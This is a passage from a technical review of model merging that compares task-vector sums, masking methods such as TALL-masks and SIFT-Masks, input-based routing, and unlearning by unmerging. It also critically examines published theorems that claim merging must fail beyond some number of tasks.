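With many more tasks, a layer would not have enough directions for all of them. Tasks would then have to share directions or use fewer, so the result would depend on how similar the tasks are and how well each works with fewer directions.

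## Are merged tasks erased, or only hard to read out?

A merged model that fails at a task may have permanently lost what the expert learned, or the sum of task vectors may still contain that information while the other tasks' changes interfere with the output. Experiments with up to 20 tasks suggest that the information is mostly still there. The evidence for hundreds or thousands of tasks is weaker, because much of what those systems retain about each task may be in the masks stored alongside the sum.

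### Tasks on separate weights

Wang and colleagues set up a merge in which addition could not erase anything. They split the weights at random into eight equal sets, assigned one set to each of the usual eight image tasks, and let fine-tuning on each task change only the weights in its set. No weight belonged to two tasks, so the sum contained every task vector intact and no signs could conflict.

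| Fine-tuning | Experts | Merged model | Normalized accuracy | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 52% |
| On separate weights | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% | 49% |

Keeping the tasks apart brought no benefit at all, much as in the harmful case in the four-weight layer.

Recovering an expert from this sum is easy. Removing the changes in the other seven sets leaves only one task's changes, which restores the expert's accuracy. Because the sets were random, knowing which weights belong to a task reveals nothing about the task, and a computer could regenerate the sets from a short seed. One vector of ordinary size can therefore store eight tasks, even though a single merged model performs them badly.

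The separation lowers performance, since experts that could change only an eighth of the weights scored three points lower. With more tasks, each expert would have fewer weights to change.

### Recovering ordinary experts with masks

Ordinary experts change overlapping sets of weights, so no mask can separate them perfectly. TALL-masks, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for the best approximation. For each weight, it can either keep the summed change or set it to zero, and it picks whichever is closer to the task's own change. With τ for the task's change and S for the sum, the mask keeps the weight if

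|τ| ≥ |S − τ|

The table applies this rule to task C from the earlier TIES example, using the plain sum of the three untrimmed vectors.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task C's own change | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Sum of all three tasks | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Mask for task C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recovered change | 0 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.04 |

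Task C comes back in recognizable form, but task A comes back less well. Task A's largest change was +0.06 on weight 1, where the sum is only +0.01, and a mask can't enlarge that sum.

Wang and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a number between 0.2 and 0.6, chosen for each task using validation data, so the masks keep more weights than the strict rule would. They also tested simpler masks of the same size that keep the largest tenth of each task's weight changes.

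| Encoder | Tasks | Base model | Plain sum | Sum with simple masks | Sum with TALL-masks | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 | 57.3% | 65.4% | 80.7% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| Small | 20 | 56.1% | 60.6% | 75.3% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Larger | 14 | 68.0% | 79.3% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 94.3% |
| Larger | 20 | 65.1% | 74.0% | 91.6% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

With TALL-masks, normalized accuracy stays at about 99% however many tasks are in the sum. It is between 99% and 100% if the masks select from a sum made with TIES instead. On the small encoder with 20 tasks, the masked sum retains 98% of the gain, compared with 13% for the plain sum. Results on language tasks were similar, with a slightly larger loss. For eleven tasks on T5-Large, the experts averaged 78.7%, the masked sum 76.5% and the plain sum 63.6%.

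The masks can also help a single fixed model. Wang and colleagues used them to find weights that matter to at most one task, removed those weights from the sum, and discarded the masks. With 20 tasks, this raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.4% on the small encoder and from 74.0% to 78.9% on the larger one. These gains are modest compared with those from applying a separate mask for each task.

### Merging 200 to 2,500 models

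Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, went from tens of tasks to thousands. They wanted to be able to delete one person's data cheaply later, so they needed masks that do not depend on the other tasks. Their method, SIFT-Masks, builds the masks during fine-tuning:

1. Draw a random list of plus and minus signs, one per weight, and use the same list for every task.
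2. Fine-tune each expert, and after every training step reset to zero any change that goes against the list.
3. Record which weights still have a change. This record is the task's mask.
4. Average all the task vectors, and apply a task's mask to the average whenever the model has to perform that task.

The hardest test used 200 invented authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. Kuo and colleagues trained one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL per author and measured the probability the model gave the correct answers. The other main tests each used posts from 500 people, with a separate model trained for each person. The tasks were to classify tweets by sentiment, Reddit comments by which of 20 forums they came from, and Stack Overflow posts by which of ten programming topics they covered.

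| Experts merged | Base model | Plain average | With TALL-masks | With SIFT-Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 invented authors | 11.1% | 11.1% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 500 Twitter users | 73.4% | 78.3% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| 500 Reddit users | 46.2% | 61.1% | 74.8% | 78.7% |
| 500 Stack Overflow users | 48.8% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.2% |

On the test with invented authors, plain merging lost everything the experts had learned. The paper also reports 94% and 99% for SIFT-Masks on this test, so its result is close to expert level in every version. TALL-masks, however, scored only 31% in one comparison.

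The plain average collapses because averaging 200 experts shrinks the changes for each author to a 200th of their size, and facts about one invented author have little in common with facts about another. For any one author, the merged model is therefore nearly the same as the base model and behaves like it. Kuo and colleagues say that rescaling the average brought no significant improvement. Lack of room in the network did not cause the collapse either, since the test uses the training questions themselves, and they note that a single model trained on all the invented authors together would eventually learn every answer.

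Plain merging did better on the other datasets because all 500 experts were learning the same job from different people's posts, and averaging keeps what they have in common. These merges show that averaging can pool hundreds of similar experts, but not that one model can hold 500 distinct skills.

Kuo and colleagues tried three models on each of the four datasets, and TALL-masks matched or beat SIFT-Masks in three of the twelve combinations, with a lead of up to 8.5 points. On harder material, SIFT-Masks raised the score from 37.4% to 80.7% with 100 experts, each trained on one medical paper, but only from 18.8% to 22.6% with 35 experts for different kinds of mathematics problem.

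Kuo and colleagues' largest merge combined LoRA adapters for 2,500 Reddit users. The separate adapters averaged 86%, while the plain average of the adapters scored 59% and SIFT-Masks scored 82%. One model trained on all the users' data reached only 74%. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a single model can't handle some of this data because people post similar generic comments in different forums. A mask can help by carrying information about the user, such as which forums they tend to post in, which a fixed model would have to get from the comment.

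### Removing every sign conflict

SIFT-Masks also tests sign conflicts more strictly than TIES does. Every expert's changes follow the same list of signs, so no two experts change a weight in opposite directions. If sign conflicts were the main reason merging fails, the average should work well even without masks.

Removing the conflicts alone doesn't recover the correct answers. On the invented authors, the conflict-free average gave the correct answers a probability of 9%, the same as the ordinary average in that comparison. Adding the masks raised the probability to 94%. In a merge of 100 Twitter users, removing the conflicts brought the merged weights closer to each expert's weights, but accuracy hardly changed until the masks were added.

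Kuo and colleagues explain this by looking at the changes that training blocked. Suppose that training an expert would lower a certain weight, but the shared list gives that weight a plus sign. The weight then stays unchanged in that expert, while other experts raise it. Averaging the experts moves the weight in a direction that is bad for the first expert's task. This can do the same damage as a sign conflict, although a zero and a plus in the task vectors don't count as one.

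### The storage bill

With 32-bit weights, the complete TALL-masks system needs 32 bits per weight for the base model, 32 for the sum and one more for each task's mask:

bits per weight = 64 + T

Separate experts need 32T bits per weight for T tasks. With 20 tasks, that is 640 bits, while the masked method needs 84, or about 13% as much. But the masks take more storage with each added task. For 500 tasks, they take up as much space as about 16 whole models (500/32), or about 31 if the models store their weights in 16 bits, as many language models do.

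LoRA reduces the storage needed because only the adapter's weights need masks. For the 2,500 Reddit users, each adapter took 38 megabytes, so storing them all separately took 95 gigabytes. The merged adapter and its masks took about 3 gigabytes, almost all of it for the masks.

### Does the mask itself carry the task?

High accuracy with masks is not good evidence that the sum stored the tasks, because the masks themselves can contain information about them. TALL-masks and SIFT-Masks both derive each mask from the expert that it later helps to recover. A mask is also large enough to hold the task itself. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 7 billion bits, whereas Tan and colleagues estimated that a rank-16 adapter for a model of that size could hold at least 80 million bits.

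One bit per weight can be enough to store most of an expert when it is not summed with others. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept only the sign of each weight change and gave all the changes in a matrix the same size. It then adjusted that size for each matrix so that the compressed model's outputs matched the expert's on ordinary web text. The paper tested 17 fine-tuned models, the largest with 70 billion weights. The table shows two of the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2.

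| Model and test | Base model | Expert | One bit per weight | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, school mathematics | 13.6 | 22.7 | 20.2 | 73% |
| 7 billion weights, truthful answers | 39.0 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 94% |
| 13 billion weights, school mathematics | 22.7 | 33.1 | 31.9 | 88% |
| 13 billion weights, truthful answers | 36.9 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 93% |

Without the adjustment, the smaller model retained only about half of the gain in mathematics and a third of the gain in truthfulness. *Less is More* (2024) similarly reports that experts lost almost none of their performance when compressed into a code that records which changes are large enough to matter, their signs and one overall size.

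Storing T experts with BitDelta takes 32 + T bits per weight, less than the 64 + T for TALL-masks, because there is no sum to store. The tasks also can't interfere, since each has its own bits. So if a system that stores one bit per weight per task recovers every expert, that alone doesn't show that the sum contributed anything specific to each task.

A rough calculation shows that a mask alone can make a list of numbers resemble a task's vector. The calculation starts with random signs unrelated to any task and keeps only those that match the signs of task A's changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, masking raises the list's cosine with task A's vector from practically zero to 1/√π, or about 0.56.

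The case is stronger for SIFT-Masks, because every weight change in its experts has the sign given in the shared list. The mask and the list together therefore give the sign of every change, as in BitDelta. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the cosine between these signs and the expert's task vector would be about 0.80.

Each author also contributes very little to the average. The masks in the 200-author merge keep about 57% of the weights. If the masks are roughly independent and the changes are similar in size, a weight that author A changed also includes changes from about 113 others, so A's contribution is less than 1% of the total. Removing A from the average but keeping A's mask would barely alter the recovered weights. The average seems to supply a typical size for each change, while the mask supplies nearly everything specific to the author.

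This argument is weaker for TALL-masks with 8 or 20 tasks, where each task makes up a larger part of the sum. A simple test would settle the question by trying to recover each task from a sum that leaves out its vector, using a mask computed in the usual way. If accuracy stayed near expert level, the mask would be storing the task. Neither paper includes this test in its main comparisons.

### Keys that contain nothing about the task

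The random keys in Zhou and colleagues' *RanDeS*, described earlier, avoid this problem. Each key comes from a seed chosen without looking at the expert, so everything the system recovers about the task must come from the sum.

Here is how the three ways of storing experts compare on the larger CLIP encoder:

| Tasks | Separate experts | Sum with TALL-masks | Sum with random keys |
|---|---|---|---|
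| 8 | 94.4%, 10.5 GB | 94.2%, 5.4 GB | 94.3%, 2.9 GB |
| 14 | 93.5%, 18.2 GB | 92.4%, 7.3 GB | 93.0%, 2.9 GB |
| 20 | 94.2%, 25.8 GB | 93.2%, 9.3 GB | 93.5%, 2.9 GB |

This is the best evidence that one sum can store 20 tasks, though it directly applies only to the scrambled sum. In a plain sum, directions that several tasks share add together, which may make them harder to separate afterwards. But scrambling doesn't increase the weights' capacity, so the results do show that a vector of this size is large enough for 20 image experts.

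Most of the benefit on images came from flipping the signs of columns. With 20 tasks, flipping alone gave 93.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for shuffling layers alone. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied the columns by random numbers of varying size instead of +1 or −1, accuracy was much lower, because undoing the scrambling no longer preserved the sizes of the other tasks' weight changes.

Results on language models were mixed. Eight Flan-T5-Base experts for GLUE tasks averaged 86.4%. The models recovered from their sum matched that average, while the plain sum averaged 79.6%. Seven GPT-2 experts averaged 82.0%, but the recovered models averaged only 76.6%. On one task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, using the keys lowered accuracy from the plain sum's 69.6% to 61.0%.

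Zhou and colleagues stopped at 20 tasks, and accuracy had barely fallen by then. A sum with random keys can therefore store at least 20 image tasks on this encoder, but these results don't show the maximum.

### Letting the input choose the weights

Masks and keys work only if something tells the system which task it is facing. Crisostomi et al. (2026), in *MASS*, get this information from the input itself. Their system starts from a merge made with Task Singular Vectors and also keeps each task's strongest directions separately. It then runs every image through the network twice:

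1. Run the image through the merged model and read the hidden state at one chosen layer.
2. For each task, measure how much of that hidden state lies outside the task's input directions. A small remainder suggests that the image belongs to the task.
3. Merge only the few tasks that fit best, and run the image through this new model.
4. Let the heads of those tasks all score the image, and take the label with the highest score.

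The system needs no training data and no one has to tell it the task. It therefore faces a harder test than the usual one, in which the merged model always gets the right head. Crisostomi compares it with the fixed merge that it starts from:

| Encoder | Tasks | Fixed merge, told the task | MASS, not told | Separate experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 83.2% | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| Small | 20 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 89.5% |
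| Larger | 8 | 91.2% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Larger | 20 | 87.5% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

MASS takes about twice the storage of the base model however many tasks it covers, because it keeps fewer directions per task as tasks are added, under the 1/T rule described in the previous section. Constant storage therefore doesn't mean that MASS could cover any number of tasks. MASS also stores the tasks separately, so its results provide little evidence about what remains of each task when they are summed.

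Much of the remaining loss seems to come from choosing the wrong task. When every image in a batch came from the same task, so the router could choose once for the whole batch, MASS reached at least 97% of the experts' accuracy in eight of nine settings. For single images, the best layer for identifying the task differs from task to task, and identification accuracy can vary by up to 40% between layers.

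Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence*, found a second weak point in the contest between heads. When several tasks, including the right one, were still candidates for a satellite image, the router ranked the right task first 90% of the time, but the right head won only 60% of the time. Their version averages the evidence from several layers, which it selects using a small set of example images, and multiplies each head's scores by the evidence for its task. The right head then won 89% of the time. This improved on the best earlier method across all nine combinations of encoder and number of tasks, by up to 2.2 points on the small encoder and 0.7 on the larger one.

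## Do the published theorems prove that merging must fail past some number?

None of the published theorems proves that merging must fail past some number of tasks. They prove narrower results, such as that each added expert changes an average less than the one before. Several of the proofs contain invalid steps or rest on assumptions that real networks don't meet. In the experiments published with the most direct of these theorems, scores level off after about four to eight adapters, but the tests don't measure how many tasks the merged models lose.

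### The variance bound

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, set out to prove that merging has an upper limit. They treat each expert's weights as draws from a bell curve with variance σ², and their simplest case gives every pair of experts the same correlation ρ. If the merge averages n experts equally, the variance of the merged weights is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This falls towards σ²ρ as n grows, and the nth expert lowers it by σ²(1 − ρ)/(n(n − 1)). If every expert has to lower the variance by at least Δ, then

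n(n − 1) ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ

Suppose σ²(1 − ρ) = 1 and each new expert must lower the variance by at least Δ = 0.01. The tenth expert lowers it by 0.0111 and the eleventh by only 0.0091, so the limit is ten. In the first version of the paper, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the bound as n ≤ σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ, which puts the limit at 100. That formula finds the point where the variance comes within Δ of its floor. The hundredth expert would lower the variance by only about 0.0001.

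The corrected algebra is sound, but the limit depends on Δ, which the user chooses. At that limit, adding another expert changes the variance only slightly. The proof doesn't involve loss or accuracy, so it can't show that the merged model gets worse there, or even that it stops improving.

Lower variance may not be an improvement. The weight changes in a LoRA adapter are centred near zero. In the physics adapter that Wang, Xu and colleagues examined, half of them lay between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The variance of such changes is about the same as their average squared size, so a merge with lower variance has a smaller update. If the experts are uncorrelated, averaging enough of them returns the model almost to the base. The plain average of 200 invented authors failed this way in the previous section.

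The bound also applies only to averages. If a merge instead adds n task vectors with a fixed coefficient λ, the variance of the total change is

λ²σ²n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is zero or positive, this grows with every expert added and never levels off. The 1/k term in the scaling law for merging, described earlier, also comes from averaging and has the same restriction.

### The width argument

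Wang, Xu and colleagues next consider all the weight settings that work nearly as well as the merge of every available expert. Close to that merge, they approximate this set by an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the loss rises slowly and short where it rises steeply. If the loss may rise by at most ε and its curvature in direction i is κᵢ, the ellipsoid extends √(2ε/κᵢ) from its centre in that direction.

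They measure the set by its Gaussian width, which is roughly how far it extends in a random direction. They assign one direction of curvature to each expert, so the width for M experts is about

√(2ε(1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + … + 1/κ_M))

A square root grows more slowly as the number inside it increases. They conclude that each expert adds less width than the one before, and that this explains why performance levels off.

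But the conclusion follows only if the values of 1/κ do not rise too fast. The table compares two cases, both with 2ε set to 1.

| Values of 1/κ | Width with 1, 2 and 3 experts | Width added by each expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.41, 1.73 | 1.00, 0.41, 0.32 |
| 1, 4, 16 | 1.00, 2.24, 4.58 | 1.00, 1.24, 2.35 |

In the second case, every expert adds more than the last. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that later experts fall increasingly in directions of low curvature. Low curvature means a high 1/κ, so their own explanation implies that the experts are closer to the second case.

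The proof also gives no reason why each expert should account for exactly one direction of curvature. The ellipsoid has as many directions as the model has weights, however many experts are merged. And the approximation requires the merge of all the experts to be at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A failed merge is unlikely to be at such a point, so the proof assumes from the start that the merge worked.

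Even if the increments did shrink, a wide set means only that many weight settings perform about equally well. Its width doesn't measure how many skills any one setting has.

### The sparsity threshold

The same paper argues that performance must decline once the merged model has too many non-zero weights. The argument uses a geometric result about whether random shapes meet. In three-dimensional space, two planes through the same point always share a line, since 2 + 2 is more than 3. Two random lines through that point share only the point, since 1 + 1 is less than 3. The general result extends this dimension counting to cones in any number of dimensions.

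For a model with d weights, of which k are non-zero, the threshold is

k ≤ d − (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_{d−k}), with fᵢ = rᵢ²/(s² + rᵢ²)

Here rᵢ is the ellipsoid's extent in direction i, and s is the distance between the merge of all the experts and a version that keeps only k of its weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that degradation is inevitable beyond this threshold.

However, no merge can exceed this threshold. Each f is at most 1 and there are d − k of them, so they add up to at most d − k, and the right-hand side is always at least k. For example, a model with ten weights, four of them non-zero, has six fractions. If each is 0.5, the threshold is 7, and if each is 1, it is 4. With nine non-zero weights, the threshold is at least 9. The inequality holds for any number of experts, so it sets no limit on merging.

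The last step of the proof supports only the weaker claim that a merge of some of the experts can leave certain weights at zero without harm, because those weights become redundant as it approaches the merge of all the experts. This does not show that making those weights nonzero would do harm.

### Experiments with two to ten adapters

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested how scores change with the number of experts merged. They trained ten LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B-it, which has about 2 billion weights, on ten parts of a public collection of instructions and answers. They merged two to ten of these adapters using two search methods. GENOME combines and randomly alters models over several generations and keeps the best, while Model Swarms shifts the weights of a group of models towards those of the best models found so far.

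The six benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, school mathematics in several languages, common sense, programming and recognizing emotions in dialogue. The table shows the average of the six scores, each from five runs. RHT is the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Method | 2 adapters | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Swarms | 40.3 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
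| GENOME with DARE and TIES | 40.6 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| GENOME with TIES | 42.2 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| GENOME with DARE | 37.6 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| RHT | 42.3 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 44.1 | 43.2 |

Scores mostly rise from two adapters to four and then change little. The paper puts the best number at about four for Model Swarms and six for GENOME, but GENOME with DARE and RHT both peak at eight. Because the peak depends on the method, these results are poor evidence for the "strict constraint" on the number of models that the paper's abstract describes.

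Many of the differences are also no larger than the variation between runs. With DARE and TIES together, GENOME scored 55.5% on general knowledge with four, six or eight adapters and 54.5% with ten. The standard deviations for eight and ten were 0.8 and 0.9 points. The clearest decline was in common sense, from 71.1% with six adapters to 69.9% with ten, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7 points.

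On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, GENOME's average score stayed between 56.4 and 56.9 from two adapters to ten. Extra adapters could barely improve that model, so its flat curve doesn't show how many adapters it could hold.

None of these benchmarks tests each adapter on the task it was trained for, so the scores don't reliably show how many of the ten adapters' skills a merged model retains. A search with all ten adapters can in principle ignore six of them and find the best merge of the other four, so a perfect search would never do worse with more adapters. A lower score with ten therefore suggests that the search became harder, or that it fitted the 200 validation questions for each benchmark too closely.

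A second set of experiments added adapters in the order physics, chemistry, biology, finance and medicine. The tests covered only physics, chemistry and biology, so the last two adapters were unlikely to help much. Going from three adapters to five lowered the score for writing titles of physics papers from 56.7 to 55.2 on Gemma but raised it from 56.3 to 57.1 on Llama. The five-adapter merge still beat a single adapter in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and task.

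Wang, Xu and colleagues cite two further results in support of their theorems:

- **Correlation between experts.** The variance bound is stricter for correlated experts, and merging physics with chemistry did better than merging two physics adapters. But the scores were 56.2 and 56.1 for titles, and 52.1 and 51.8 for translation.
- **Number of directions.** The number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation among the adapters was close to the number of adapters at which scores peaked. Ten adapters can't vary in more than ten directions in a model of any size, so this match says little about how much room the model has.

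RHT subtracts random noise from the merged weights and then applies a curve that enlarges small values relative to large ones. On seven text classification tasks with GPT-2, it improved three existing methods by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Its theorem is meant to show that the new weights have heavy tails (extreme values are more common than in a bell curve) and that this lets the merged model cover more functions.

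For a single expert, though, the paper's formula gives thinner tails than a bell curve. Heavy tails appear only when the merge mixes experts whose variances can be arbitrarily large, and ten adapters have only ten finite variances. The proof of greater coverage compares how many members of a family of probability distributions have heavy tails with how many do not, rather than comparing the functions that two networks can compute. The theorem does not explain the measured gains, though they may be real.

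### The rate-distortion theorem

Cao and colleagues, who studied why some language tasks collapse after merging, also present a theorem. They describe it as a fundamental limit that applies to any merging method, and Song and Zheng repeat that description in their survey.

The theorem compares the experts' hidden states at one layer. The distance between two experts is the root of the average squared distance between their hidden states on the same inputs. Let D be the largest such distance between any two experts, called the diameter. The distortion of a merged model is its average squared distance from the expert it matches worst. If each hidden state has m numbers, the least possible distortion lies between

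D²/4 and D² × m/(2(m + 1))

An example with two experts shows where the lower figure comes from. Suppose their hidden states are the single numbers 0 and 2, so D² = 4. A merged model with hidden state 1 has a squared distance of 1 from each, a quarter of D². Moving it closer to one expert would take it further from the other.

With three experts, it may be impossible to keep the squared distance to each one down to a quarter of D². If their hidden states are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, D² is 4. The best compromise is the centre, whose squared distance from each corner is 4/3, or a third of D². The share rises to three eighths with four equally distant experts and to seven sixteenths with eight, but it stays below a half for any number of experts.

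For a given diameter, adding experts beyond two can therefore at most double the unavoidable distortion. An expert whose hidden states lie among those of the others may not raise the distortion at all, while one distant expert can raise it a lot. This fits the earlier finding that a single badly matched task can spoil a merge, but it does not set a maximum number of tasks.

Cao and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, some merge has a distortion no higher than the upper figure. Their introduction instead presents this figure as the lowest distortion that any averaging merge can achieve. They also derive a test that accepts a group of experts only if the upper figure, about half of D² for a large model, is within the user's limit. Suppose that two experts with long hidden states are a distance of 2 apart, so D² = 4 and the upper figure is about 2. With a limit of 1.5, the test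 would reject them, even though a merged model midway between them would have a distortion of 1.

### Which parts of that proof hold

The lower figure requires hardly any assumptions. If two experts are a distance D apart, no model can be closer than D/2 to both, so its squared distance from at least one of them must be at least D²/4. This applies to any model, including one trained jointly on all the tasks.

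The floor applies so widely that it can't explain why merging fails. It applies even to the jointly trained model, which nearly matched the separate experts on the eight image tasks. A model doesn't have to copy the experts' hidden states to give the right answers. The theorem also compares all the experts on the same inputs, so to have low distortion, a merged model has to match the traffic-sign expert on handwritten digits as well as on traffic signs. A useful model needs to match each expert only on that expert's own task, and it could do so perfectly and still have a large distortion by this measure.

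The upper figure depends on a much stronger assumption, that averaging the experts' weights also averages their hidden states. This can fail when a hidden value is the product of two weights in successive layers. If expert A has weights 2 and 0, and expert B has 0 and 2, both produce a hidden value of 0. Averaging their weights gives 1 and 1, so the merged model produces 1 instead of 0.

Cao and colleagues derive this averaging of hidden states from linear mode connectivity, the observation that weighted averages of related models often keep a low loss. But a low loss doesn't imply that hidden states average in this way. They also assume that every weighted average of the experts has a low training loss. If that loss covers all the tasks, the assumption rules out collapse in any averaging merge, and collapse is what the theorem is supposed to explain.

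The proof has another gap, even if hidden states do average. It finds the best compromise for one input at a time, but a merged model has to use the same weights for every input. If each hidden state is one number, the formula gives a ceiling of a quarter of D². But three experts tested on two inputs can still form the triangle above, with one input on each axis, and the best compromise is then a third of D². With many inputs, the correct ceiling for N experts is D²(N − 1)/(2N), which is still below half of D².

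The theorem is named after rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits a sender must transmit to keep the receiver's error, called distortion, below a given level. Here the bits identify which expert's output the user wants. A fixed merged model receives no such bits, so its distortion can't go below the minimum possible without them. Cao and colleagues add that any lower distortion requires at least log₂N bits, enough to name one of N experts.

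That is too strict. Suppose four experts have hidden values of 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1. The best fixed model has a value of 5.05, with a worst squared distance of about 25.5. One bit can select either the low pair or the high pair, which cuts the worst squared distance to 0.0025, but the theorem would require two bits for any improvement.

The claim that the limit holds for every method also fits poorly with other evidence. Song and Zheng cite a 2026 study in which the properties that predicted a successful merge overlapped by only 46.7% between methods. A pair of experts that merged well with one method could fail with another.

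### Staying between the experts

A more recent theorem, in *Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), concerns where merged weights can lie when the merge coefficients are all zero or positive and add up to 1. The base model then cancels out of the formula, leaving a weighted average of the experts' weights. This average lies in the experts' convex hull, which is the line segment between two experts, the triangle between three, and the corresponding shape for more.

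This is correct, but it doesn't cover task arithmetic in general. In the toy model at the start of this report, both experts have a third weight of 0.08. Averaging the experts keeps it at 0.08, but adding both task vectors in full lowers it to 0.06, which puts the merged model outside the line segment between the experts. With eight tasks, the plain sum is a weighted average of the experts only when λ is 1/8.

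TIES can leave the hull too. In the earlier TIES example, the merge used task A's full change on one model weight and task C's full change on another. A weighted average cannot do both, because the first would require averaging in only A and the second only C.

Wang, Guo and colleagues also show that Model Swarms can leave the convex hull because it moves away from the worst model found so far, which gives some experts negative coefficients. The coefficients still add up to 1, so the search stays within the experts' affine hull. For two experts, the affine hull is the whole line through them, not just the segment between them. For ten, it has at most nine dimensions, however many weights the model has.

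Their own method, MERGEvolve, starts from a merge and then tries random changes to the weights, moving towards those that improve the score. Since the changes point in random directions, the resulting model can also leave the affine hull. The experiments ran ten rounds of ten random changes each. They used a formula that makes the merging coefficients add up to 0, so even the starting merge does not meet the theorem's condition.

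Confining a merge to the hull can reduce accuracy because better weights may lie outside it, as Yang and colleagues found when they trained a merged model further. But the hull theorem does not bound the loss inside the hull. Adding an expert can only enlarge the hull, so for a fixed set of tasks, the best available average never gets worse. Merging gets harder because a single point in the hull must also perform each new task.

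### The missing link to model size

A theorem about the capacity of a model's weights should give a maximum number of tasks that depends on how many weights the model has. The variance bound doesn't include the number of weights, so for the same σ², ρ and Δ it gives the same limit for a model with a million weights as for one with a trillion. The sparsity formula does include it, but every merge satisfies the formula. In the rate-distortion theorem, m is the length of the hidden state, and increasing it only moves the upper figure from a quarter of D² towards a half. The hull theorem applies unchanged to a model of any size.

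The earlier bit-counting bound does depend on size and rules out an unlimited number of unrelated tasks, but it is too loose to give a useful maximum.

A useful theorem would have to prove a minimum loss on the tasks themselves for any choice of scaling coefficients. It would have to derive that minimum from measurable properties of the experts, such as the rank of their updates and the overlap between their directions. It would also have to state which merging methods it covers, because the plain sum, direction-based merges and joint training reach very different accuracies with the same network.

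## Does subtracting behaviours run into the same limit?

Subtraction runs into a similar limit when it targets something the model learned in its ordinary training, but not when it removes a task vector added earlier. Both operations are called unlearning. Removing an added vector, known as unmerging, is exact however many vectors are removed, and researchers have unmerged 500 tasks from one model without harming the remaining tasks. Negation is only approximate, because it subtracts a newly trained vector from a model that learned the behaviour in some other way. One series of plain negations ruined a language model within ten steps.

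### Taking back a vector that was added

Suppose that a merged model has the weights θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ). Subtracting λτᵤ gives exactly the weights that the merge would have had without task u, apart from rounding. If the merge is an average τ̄ of n task vectors, the new average is

(nτ̄ − τᵤ)/(n − 1)

For example, if three tasks change a weight by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the average change is +0.02. Removing the second task gives (0.06 + 0.01)/2 = 0.035, the average of the other two. The result is the average of the remaining tasks regardless of how many are removed or in what order.

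This works only if the developer can produce the same τᵤ again. Kuo and colleagues save storage by keeping only the sum and retraining the expert when someone asks for a deletion. The retraining must repeat the original run exactly, with the same random seed, deterministic low-level operations, and identical software and hardware. Any error in the reproduced vector stays in the merged model. The developer must also keep the person's data until the deletion.

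The merging method must not mix information between tasks either. TIES uses all the task vectors to choose the sign of each merged parameter, so removing one task can change the signs used for the rest. TALL-masks has the same problem because each mask depends on the sum of all the task vectors. To delete one of 500 tasks, it has to retrain the other 499 experts, which takes 9,980 training steps in Kuo and colleagues' set-up. SIFT-Masks builds each mask from its own task alone, so it needs only the 20 steps that reproduce the deleted expert. It also has to discard that task's mask, which may hold much of what was specific to the task.

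Kuo and colleagues removed between one and all 500 tasks from a merge. Performance on the remaining tasks rose as they removed more, because fewer vectors interfered with each other in the average. Once they had removed every task, accuracy returned to the base model's level. Removing tasks therefore relieves the limit on merging and does not run into a limit of its own.

They also compared the computation needed with that of retraining a joint model after every deletion. Removing the tasks one by one means retraining on 499 single tasks in total, against 499 + 498 + … + 1, or about 125,000, for the joint model. Their figure of 250 times less computation comes from this ratio and assumes that joint training takes as much computation per task as training a separate expert. But their joint model trained for at most 800 steps and each expert for 20, so the saving in steps would be at most about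 40 times.

### Subtracting a vector that was never added

Suppose that the unwanted data originally contributed a change δ to the weights. If a developer now fine-tunes a copy of the model on that data and subtracts the resulting vector τ, the new weights are

θ₀ − λτ = (θ₀ − δ) + (δ − λτ)

The first bracket is the model without that contribution, and the second is the error. The error is zero only if λτ equals δ, which is unlikely. The model can already produce the behaviour when fine-tuning starts, so τ reflects what it had left to learn. If it could already recite a text perfectly, fine-tuning would change almost nothing, leaving almost nothing to subtract. The weight changes from training on mixed data also aren't a simple sum of contributions from each part of the data, so there may be no separate δ.

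Negation can still work well because moving the weights backwards along τ often damages the target behaviour more than other behaviours, as it did on the usual eight image tasks. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) used those tasks to compare negation with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the target. On the small CLIP encoder, gradient ascent cut average accuracy on the target task to 2.7%, but it also cut accuracy on ImageNet, the control, to 0.3%. With negation, ImageNet accuracy was 64.9%.

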